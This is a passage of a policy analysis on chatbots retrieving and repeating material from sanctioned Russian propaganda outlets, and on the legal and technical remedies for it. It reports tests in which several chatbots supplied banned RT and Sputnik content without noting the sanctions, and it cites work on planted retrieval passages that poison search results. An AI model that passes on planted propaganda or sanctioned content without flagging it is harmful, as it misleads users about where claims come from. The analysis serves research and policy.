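A US listing would probably not stop a chatbot from linking to, summarising or quoting R-FBI's articles. US sanctions normally prohibit providing funds, goods or services to a sanctioned party or for its benefit, and receiving them from it. The US Treasury can fine a company even if it did not know it was breaking the rules. But most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which does not let the president restrict the import or export of "informational materials", in any format or medium. Congress added this exemption in 1988 and later widened it. In 2020 two federal judges relied on it when they blocked parts of the Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, so it matters for online services.

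The Treasury's rules limit the exemption to finished works, so an American company could not commission a new investigation from R-FBI, or edit or market articles on its behalf. A chatbot's summary alters an existing article, but the exemption probably still covers it because the chatbot writes it for the user and not as a service to R-FBI. The First Amendment would make it even harder for the government to prohibit such answers.

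British asset freezes work much like the EU's. They forbid providing funds or economic resources to a sanctioned party or for its benefit. The FCDO explains that they bind everyone in the UK, and UK persons anywhere in the world. They do not apply to R-FBI without a UK listing.

Britain also has "internet services sanctions", which are closer to the EU's broadcasting ban. Social media companies must take reasonable steps to keep a sanctioned party's content from UK users, internet providers must do the same for its websites, and app stores for its apps. The government applied these sanctions to ten people in July 2026, according to *Financial Sanction Notice 53 of 2026* (2026) from the Turks and Caicos Islands regulator, the TCI Financial Services Commission. If Britain applied them to R-FBI, internet providers would have to try to block its site. A chatbot does not fit easily into any of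 the three groups, and might still fetch R-FBI's articles using a server in another country.

### The Reporters Without Borders investigation

In June and August 2026, Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom group, tested how six chatbots respond to requests for content that the EU has banned. It asked them for news from RT, Sputnik and other sanctioned Russian outlets.

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok complied with RSF's requests by retrieving headlines, writing detailed summaries, and supplying links and word-for-word extracts, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). They did not consistently mention that the outlets were under sanctions. Some did this after coming across web pages that explicitly said the outlets were sanctioned, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run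 outlets, RSF finds* (2026). Google's Gemini and Mistral's Vibe resisted at first but complied when RSF repeated its requests, and only Meta AI refused.

RSF takes Meta AI's refusal as proof that compliance is technically possible. That is a fair conclusion for requests that name RT or Sputnik, because a chatbot can recognise the names. The refusal does not show that Meta AI would recognise a copy of an RT article on an unfamiliar website, or an R-FBI story under Leiroz's byline. Meta's record is also mixed, since Science Feedback found in July 2024 that some sanctioned outlets and propagandists were still using its services.

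The Insider does not give the number of requests or the country from which RSF sent them, so the results reveal little about how often each chatbot complies. They are still good evidence that several leading products do not effectively block the best-known outlets banned in Europe. OpenAI's objection to the Demos study does not apply here because RSF tested the finished products.

RSF's examples are legally much stronger than Demos's because the chatbots in them reproduced text from outlets under the broadcasting ban, which is the clearest case in the table. But someone who asks for RT's headlines knows where they come from, while a user who asks about blackouts in Ukraine and receives R-FBI's story may not know that it comes from a sanctioned outlet. EU sanctions probably permit the answer about blackouts.

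RSF asked the Commission to investigate whether OpenAI was failing to prevent systemic disinformation risks in ChatGPT, and to begin infringement proceedings against the other AI services. The first request relies on the EU's Digital Services Act, because national authorities are mainly responsible for enforcing sanctions against companies. OpenAI told RSF that it took the findings seriously and would look at them more closely. The Insider mentions no response from the other companies or the Commission.

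Chatbots are only one way around the ban. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that most sanctioned Kremlin-linked media sites were still accessible in Europe, according to UNITED24 Media's *Despite EU Sanctions, Kremlin Propaganda Remains Online Across Europe, Investigation Finds*. A national authority that has not made its internet providers block RT's website may not be quick to act against an AI company whose chatbot quotes it. Where the blocks do work, a chatbot can bypass them, because it may fetch the page from a server outside the EU and pass the text to a user inside it.

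### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act regulates online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. It does not make false statements illegal. Its strictest rules apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must assess each year whether they pose a systemic risk, for example to elections or public debate, and take reasonable steps to reduce it. They must also undergo independent audits and give researchers access to certain data. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

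OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had 120.4 million monthly EU users for September 2025, more than two and a half times the threshold. The feature probably also meets the Act's definition of a search engine, a service that searches in principle all websites and returns results "in any format". A written answer with links seems to fit that description. OpenAI could object that ChatGPT often replies without searching, which would raise the question of whether the rules covered the whole product or only answers based on a search.

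The strictest duties apply to a large service only from four months after the Commission formally designates it. RSF assumes in its demand that OpenAI already has these duties, but The Insider does not report a designation, so it is unclear whether they applied to ChatGPT when RSF ran its tests. If they did, OpenAI would have to consider the risk from R-FBI's stories even though the broadcasting ban does not cover them.

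The law is clearer on AI features inside services that the Commission has already designated. It designated Google Search in 2023, so Google must include AI Overviews when it assesses the risks of Search. The same applies to AI features in Microsoft's Bing, and to Grok where it is part of X. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over Grok. That case was about sexualised images, but it shows that the Commission is willing to use the Act against a large platform's chatbot.

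Stand-alone chatbots with fewer users, perhaps including Claude and Vibe, have much lighter duties, if any. A model that a developer uses through an API is even less likely to be covered by the Act, because its supplier is not offering a search service to the public. The Demos results would therefore be weak evidence in a case against ChatGPT or Gemini.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act applies to models as well as finished products, so it applies more directly to what Demos tested. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including serious, large-scale harm to society. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who do not comply.

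Repeating an R-FBI story probably would not count as a systemic risk. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to a model's most advanced capabilities, but small and fairly simple models made the mistakes that Nilsson-Julien describes. The code of practice that developers can follow to show compliance lists "harmful manipulation" as a main risk, meaning the deliberate distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. A chatbot that repeats claims from an unreliable web page is not obviously doing that.

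Companies must also tell people when they are talking to an AI system, but the Act does not require a chatbot to reveal that one of its sources is under sanctions. Under a third duty, developers must publish a summary of their training data, including the websites from which they took the most material. R-FBI's site may be too small to appear, but researchers could use a summary to check whether a model had learned from the Pravda network. GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small 3.2 all came out before these rules took effect in August 2025, so their developers have until August 2027 to comply.

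### The UK's Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act covers search services and services on which users share content. Ofcom, the regulator, said in November 2024 that a generative AI tool can count as a search service if it searches several websites or databases. ChatGPT with web search seems to qualify, while a model that answers only from its training does not seem to.

A search service must limit the risk that users encounter certain kinds of illegal content, including content that amounts to foreign interference under the National Security Act 2023. This offence can cover misleading people about who is speaking, which R-FBI does when it presents itself as a human rights organisation. But publishing a false story for a foreign state is an offence only if the publisher intends a harmful effect, or is reckless about causing one, such as manipulating how people take part in British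 politics or damaging the country's interests.

That would be hard to establish for a story about crypto farms in Ukraine, even if its writers hoped it would weaken British support for Kyiv. An AI company would have to judge a page's purpose from what it reasonably knew, and few would do so for every page in a search. The Act also does little about answers that are merely wrong. Demos' *Electoral Hallucinations* (2026) tested five AI services on a single day before the 2026 Scottish election, found them unreliable and pointed to a "regulatory gap".

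## Proposed remedies and the responses of companies and politicians

According to the blogger flyingpenguin, *GEO for Geopolitics* argues that Britain should extend its regulation of online platforms to large language models and calls for "black-lists", presumably of sites that AI systems should not retrieve. Demos addressed its recommendations to government, AI companies and civil society, but The Living Library gives only their general aims, such as disrupting hostile operations and making AI a trusted source of knowledge. Neither Nilsson-Julien nor Miller lists the recommendations themselves.

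Wider regulation would matter most for models that companies sell to developers. The Online Safety Act seems to cover ChatGPT with web search but not a model supplied without search, such as Mistral Small 3.2. Parliament could require Mistral to test how such a model handles known propaganda. But once developers have downloaded the model, they choose the search tool and the instructions. So a duty on whoever runs the search would do more to address R-FBI's pages than a duty on whoever trained the model.

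Demos' *Epistemic Security* (2026), published in August, proposes a broader programme in which the next government would coordinate its departments, update regulation, confront unaccountable corporate power and dependence on foreign suppliers, and revive trusted news and local information. More local news would give chatbots better pages to find, which an exclusion list cannot do because it only removes bad ones.

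### Excluding listed sites from retrieval

A search tool applies an exclusion list by comparing each result's web address with the list and removing any match before the text reaches the model. The check is fast and works in every language because it doesn't require assessing whether a story is true.

A list of propaganda sites fails when the propaganda moves to a new domain. The Pravda network alone operates about 182 domains across 74 countries, according to a figure quoted by UTS, almost as many as the 191 sites on the list that GDI tested with Claude. Whoever keeps the list must notice each new domain, find out who is behind it and add it. If that takes two weeks and the publisher moves every four, the current site is missing from the list half the time. A list that names R-FBI's site also does not cover Leiroz's version on VT Foreign Policy.

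In GDI's trial, the list removed the sites from Claude's search results almost entirely, but Claude agreed with the false claims about as often as before. GDI also saw Claude read TASS, RT and Sputnik but never saw Mistral Large do so, yet Mistral presented false or contested claims as true more often. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of excluding outlets, but avoiding the best-known state outlets wasn't enough to protect Mistral's users.

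A list can also include sites that do not belong on it, especially if a program compiles it. Suppose a program examines 100,000 sites, of which 500 spread propaganda for hostile states, and it lists 95% of those and only 1% of the rest. The list would contain 475 propaganda sites and 995 others, so about two-thirds of it would be wrong. Human reviewers could remove most of the mistakes, but they would slow down a process that is automated mainly for speed.

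### The case against exclusion lists

Governments or private organisations could decide which sites to exclude. The EU publishes its reasons for sanctioning an outlet, and the outlet can challenge them in court, but the official lists are short and slow to change. Private organisations can act faster, but they answer to fewer people and may have a financial interest. GDI, which recommends a dynamic exclusion list, gets some of its funding from technology companies that license its own list, according to the Wikipedia article *Global Disinformation Index*. Its other funders include charitable trusts and government bodies, and critics have accused it of political bias. NewsGuard may have a similar financial interest, because it sells the kind of data that it found so effective at filtering out Russian claims.

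Organisations that compile these lists have also become political targets. The US government barred Clare Melford, chief executive of the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), and other civil society leaders from travelling to the United States. GDI says a federal court stayed the immigration policy behind the ban in July 2026. An American AI company might hesitate to adopt a list from an organisation whose chief executive the US government had barred.

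Excluding these sources would hinder people who need them. A journalist investigating R-FBI might want a chatbot to find every version of the mining story and work out which came first, but a chatbot that cannot retrieve the outlet's site would be of little help. It would also be less useful to someone who had seen the story on X and wanted to know who started it. A company could make an exception when a user asks for R-FBI by name, since that person already knows the source. EU sanctions would probably permit this for R-FBI, but the same exception for RT could breach the broadcasting ban.

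Lists may also restrict lawful speech. Dropping all of VT Foreign Policy because of Leiroz would also remove its other contributors from chatbots' answers. A government could even press companies to add its opponents' websites. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) gives some reason to worry about official influence on chatbots. It reports on a study in which major models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders around the world. The study was about refusals rather than missing search results. Unlike a refusal, a page that never reached the model would not be visible to users.

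A chatbot without an exclusion list also favours some sources over others. EU DisinfoLab describes a study by Agora Digitale Transformation, a Berlin research centre, which found that every AI-generated news answer involves a hidden editorial choice about sources. A search tool that passes five pages to a model, for example, leaves out the rest of the web. The secrecy of exclusion lists is therefore a stronger objection than their lack of neutrality. Companies could publish their lists and let site owners appeal, although a public list would also show R-FBI's associates which domains to replace.

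### Labelling sanctioned sources

GDI favours adding context as well as excluding sites. Context is more useful to someone who has already seen a false story, because it explains where the story came from. If sites are excluded, that person may get an answer that does not mention R-FBI.

When a search tool passes the model an extract from R-FBI's site, it could attach a short note that the EU sanctioned the outlet in July 2025 for taking part in information operations. The company could also print the note beside the link in the finished answer, which would be more reliable because it would not depend on the model repeating it.

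No one seems to have tested such labels directly, but some chatbots in the Reporters Without Borders test mentioned the sanctions when a page they had found included that information. A note from the search tool would supply this information every time. It would directly address the 30.9% of answers in the Demos test that did not warn users about the source. It might help less with the 16.6%, since a model can mention the sanctions and still treat the allegation as plausible.

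The label has to cover everything the model reads. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so the researchers had to work out from the text which sources it had used. A label shown only beside links would have missed some of those sources.

Warning labels depend on the same lists as exclusion, so they miss the same sites. If a chatbot cites R-FBI with a warning and VT Foreign Policy without one, readers may take the second link as independent confirmation from a safer source. The label also has to name the authority that imposed the sanctions, because official lists differ. R-FBI is on the EU's list but apparently not on Britain's. A sanction also does not prove that a particular story is false, so GDI wants chatbots to state plainly when no reputable outlet has confirmed a claim, which would help even with unlisted sites.

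Wrongly labeling a site does less damage than wrongly excluding it, since readers can still open the page and judge it. This is a good reason to label doubtful sites and exclude only those whose purpose is well established.

### Detecting copies of one source

Eight copies of the mining story count as one piece of evidence, and software can find some copies by comparing texts. A common method splits each article into overlapping runs of, say, five words, then divides the number of runs that two articles share by the total number of distinct runs across both. The result is 1 for identical articles and 0 for articles with no run in common.

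An article of 1,000 words has 996 runs of five words. If a copyist changes one word in the middle, five runs change, so the two articles share 991 of their 1,001 distinct runs and score 0.99. If the copyist changes every fifth word, every run contains a changed word and the score falls to 0, although 80% of the words are the same. A language model can rewrite an article that thoroughly in seconds.

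Software can instead compare the meaning of the texts, which also works for many translations. But two newspapers' independent reports of the same missile strike will also have similar meanings, and treating them as one source would discard real confirmation. Shared unusual details are a better clue. If several articles mention 15 to 20 crypto farms, the same seven power stations and an anonymous engineer at Energoatom, they almost certainly share a source. Many copies also name their source, as Leiroz names R-FBI.

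Claude did something like this in GDI's study without any special tool. In its answer about Volnoye, it wrote that all the reports it had found came from Russian state media quoting Russia's Defence Ministry. The same approach would be useful for R-FBI's stories, because a reader who learns that every report goes back to one outlet will not count the links as separate confirmations. But this is only one answer, and the copies were easy to trace because they openly credited the ministry.

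Checking a document's origin is easier in a closed collection. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes verifying the origin of documents in the collections that US federal agencies use to answer questions about taxes and benefits. It cites earlier work in which ten planted passages, 0.04% of the collection, achieved a retrieval success rate of 98.2%. An agency can refuse any document that did not come from an approved office. A chatbot that searches the open web would lose most of the web's usefulness if it did the same.

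Grouping copies also doesn't fill the data void. If all eight pages about the crypto farms come from R-FBI, removing the duplicates still leaves the model with only R-FBI's version.

### Publishing reliable material

People who think data voids are the main problem tend to favour filling them. A fact-checking organisation could look for recent R-FBI stories that have no reliable coverage and publish a page about each. Each page would need to describe the allegation in the words people are likely to use, explain what is wrong with it and allow AI search tools to read the page. The page on the mining story could set out the inconsistent sums and the Russian attacks on the grid. These pages would also help people who use ordinary search engines.

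The evidence for this remedy is indirect, but it is better than the evidence for labels or copy detection. Chatbots did fairly well in the test by NPR and NewsGuard, which used only stories that NewsGuard had fact-checked. But the test did not include stories without fact-checks for comparison, so the fact-checks may not be why the chatbots did well.

The main obstacle to fact-checking is the volume of stories. UTS quotes an estimate that the Pravda network publishes around 155 a day. If a fact-checker needed four hours for each, refuting them all would take 620 hours a day, or the work of about 78 people on eight-hour shifts without a day off. Many of the stories repeat earlier ones, but refuting them would still be more than most organisations could manage.

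R-FBI's output is far smaller. It published only five of the stories about Moldova that Nazari and colleagues catalogued in the summer of 2025, and Demos took all 50 of its claims from ten articles. A small team could probably keep up, but it would still have to choose which stories to refute, since a refutation can introduce people to a claim they would never have seen. That risk is smaller for a page that mostly reaches people searching for the story than for a social media post.

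Fact-checkers also need time, and a false video can spread before anyone has established where it came from, as the Talarico case showed. Until then, the best answer a chatbot can give is that no reliable source has confirmed the claim, and publishers cannot supply that answer in advance. GDI expects data voids to remain a challenge for chatbots, as they have always been for search engines.

### The complaints about publicity and funding

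The blogger at Flyingpenguin objects that the Demos report helps the propagandists it exposes, because they have to persuade their funders that their work succeeds, and a British study with that finding serves as an advertisement. The blogger mentions that Margarita Simonyan, RT's editor-in-chief, cites Western research as proof that RT is effective. The Social Design Agency's folder of press coverage for the Kremlin suggests that other Russian operations do this too.

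This is a fair reason to avoid exaggeration, but not to withhold the results, because AI companies cannot block or label R-FBI's material if researchers do not tell them about it. Demos could have limited the problem by stressing that the models rejected the claims in 52% of answers and that nobody had measured how many users saw the bad answers. Miller's page gives the 16.6% and 30.9% figures but omits the 52%.

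Flyingpenguin adds that Will Perrin, the study's alleged funder, managed the policy paper that led to the creation of Ofcom, chaired the coalition that campaigned for the Online Safety Act and advises the network implementing it. Even if he paid for the study, that would not make the proposal for wider regulation wrong, and many funders support research on subjects they care about. The blogger goes much further, calling the study a push for "state censorship". It is unclear whether Demos has answered either complaint.

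### What the companies said

OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that it has teams dedicated to disrupting low-credibility or suspected covert influence operations. Mistral said it takes the fight against disinformation extremely seriously and continually invests in detecting and preventing it. The person familiar with Anthropic said the company has a threat intelligence team that looks for foreign influence operations, as well as enforcement systems to limit the spread of misinformation. Google and xAI had not replied when Euronews published the article.

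These statements are mostly about a different problem, the misuse of the companies' own products. A threat intelligence team typically looks for such misuse, as OpenAI did in August when it banned the accounts promoting the International Burke Institute. But a model can retrieve R-FBI's pages even if R-FBI has no OpenAI account. In the remarks Nilsson-Julien reports, no company said that it excludes R-FBI's site, labels sanctioned sources or checks whether several links lead to the same story. OpenAI and Mistral also objected to the choice of models, but that does not explain how their finished products would treat the outlet.

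It is unclear whether any of the five companies has changed a product because of the study. OpenAI later told Reporters Without Borders that it would look more closely at that group's findings on RT and Sputnik. The Council on Foreign Relations reported that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the false allegation about Talarico in October, three months after Demos published, so at least those two companies had not solved the wider problem by then. Whether the companies' search tools still return R-FBI's site is a narrower question that they could easily answer.

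### The British government's response

Nilsson-Julien quotes no politicians, but the government had already explained its general position. Kanishka Narayan wrote to a parliamentary committee about disinformation in January, when he was minister for AI and online safety. *The changing role of AI leaders as global priorities evolve* (Capacity, 2026) reports his appointment as AI minister in July 2026. In extracts from the letter published by Beyond the Vote (2026), he said that the foreign interference offence requires companies to take "systemic action" against state-sponsored disinformation. He also called the existing laws a foundation and "not the end of the conversation". That leaves room for the regulation Demos wants without committing the government to it. Narayan also emphasised media literacy, which might help a reader question a link to R-FBI but would not change what a chatbot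 retrieves.

The largest step since July came on 22 September, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain would create a National Centre for Information Defence to "detect, attribute and disrupt" disinformation from hostile states. Martin (2026) reports in *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation* that the centre could bring together work now spread across several departments. This is close to the coordination Demos had asked for in August, though Demos probably did not inspire the idea. The Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) welcomed the announcement and noted that it had recommended such a centre in March, after seeing how France and Sweden had set up their own.

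France's agency, VIGINUM, has documented dozens of Storm-1516's operations. A British centre of this kind might help with chatbots by publishing the addresses of new sites and the evidence linking them to a state. AI companies could then update their exclusion lists and labels sooner, and outsiders could check the reasons for each change.

But the centre may not be planned with this in mind. Martin reports that the Cabinet Office is leading the initial work with intelligence agencies, other departments, the police and social media companies, but does not mention AI developers. Markovic (2026), in *UK gears up for fight against Russia’s disinformation machine*, writes that the centre will target Russian disinformation and AI-driven fakes. Miller is concerned with propaganda aimed at AI rather than made with it. A team that looks only for fake videos could miss R-FBI's written investigations,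 which can be produced without AI.

The centre will also face the political dispute over exclusion lists. In *The UK Gets Serious About Countering Disinformation* (2026), the American disinformation researcher Nina Jankowicz asks whether the centre can survive a backlash over "censorship". She compares the plan with a similar attempt by the US Department of Homeland Security in 2022, which she says failed miserably. The centre would find the charge of censorship much harder to answer if it ordered companies to exclude sites than if it published its evidence and let them decide.

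A new body will take time to build, and Chatham House's *In the UK's fight against foreign disinformation* (2026) argues that Britain must also make better use of the resources it already has. Officials could start by adding R-FBI to the British sanctions list. The outlet does not appear to be on it, so a chatbot that excluded or labelled sources based only on that list would miss R-FBI.
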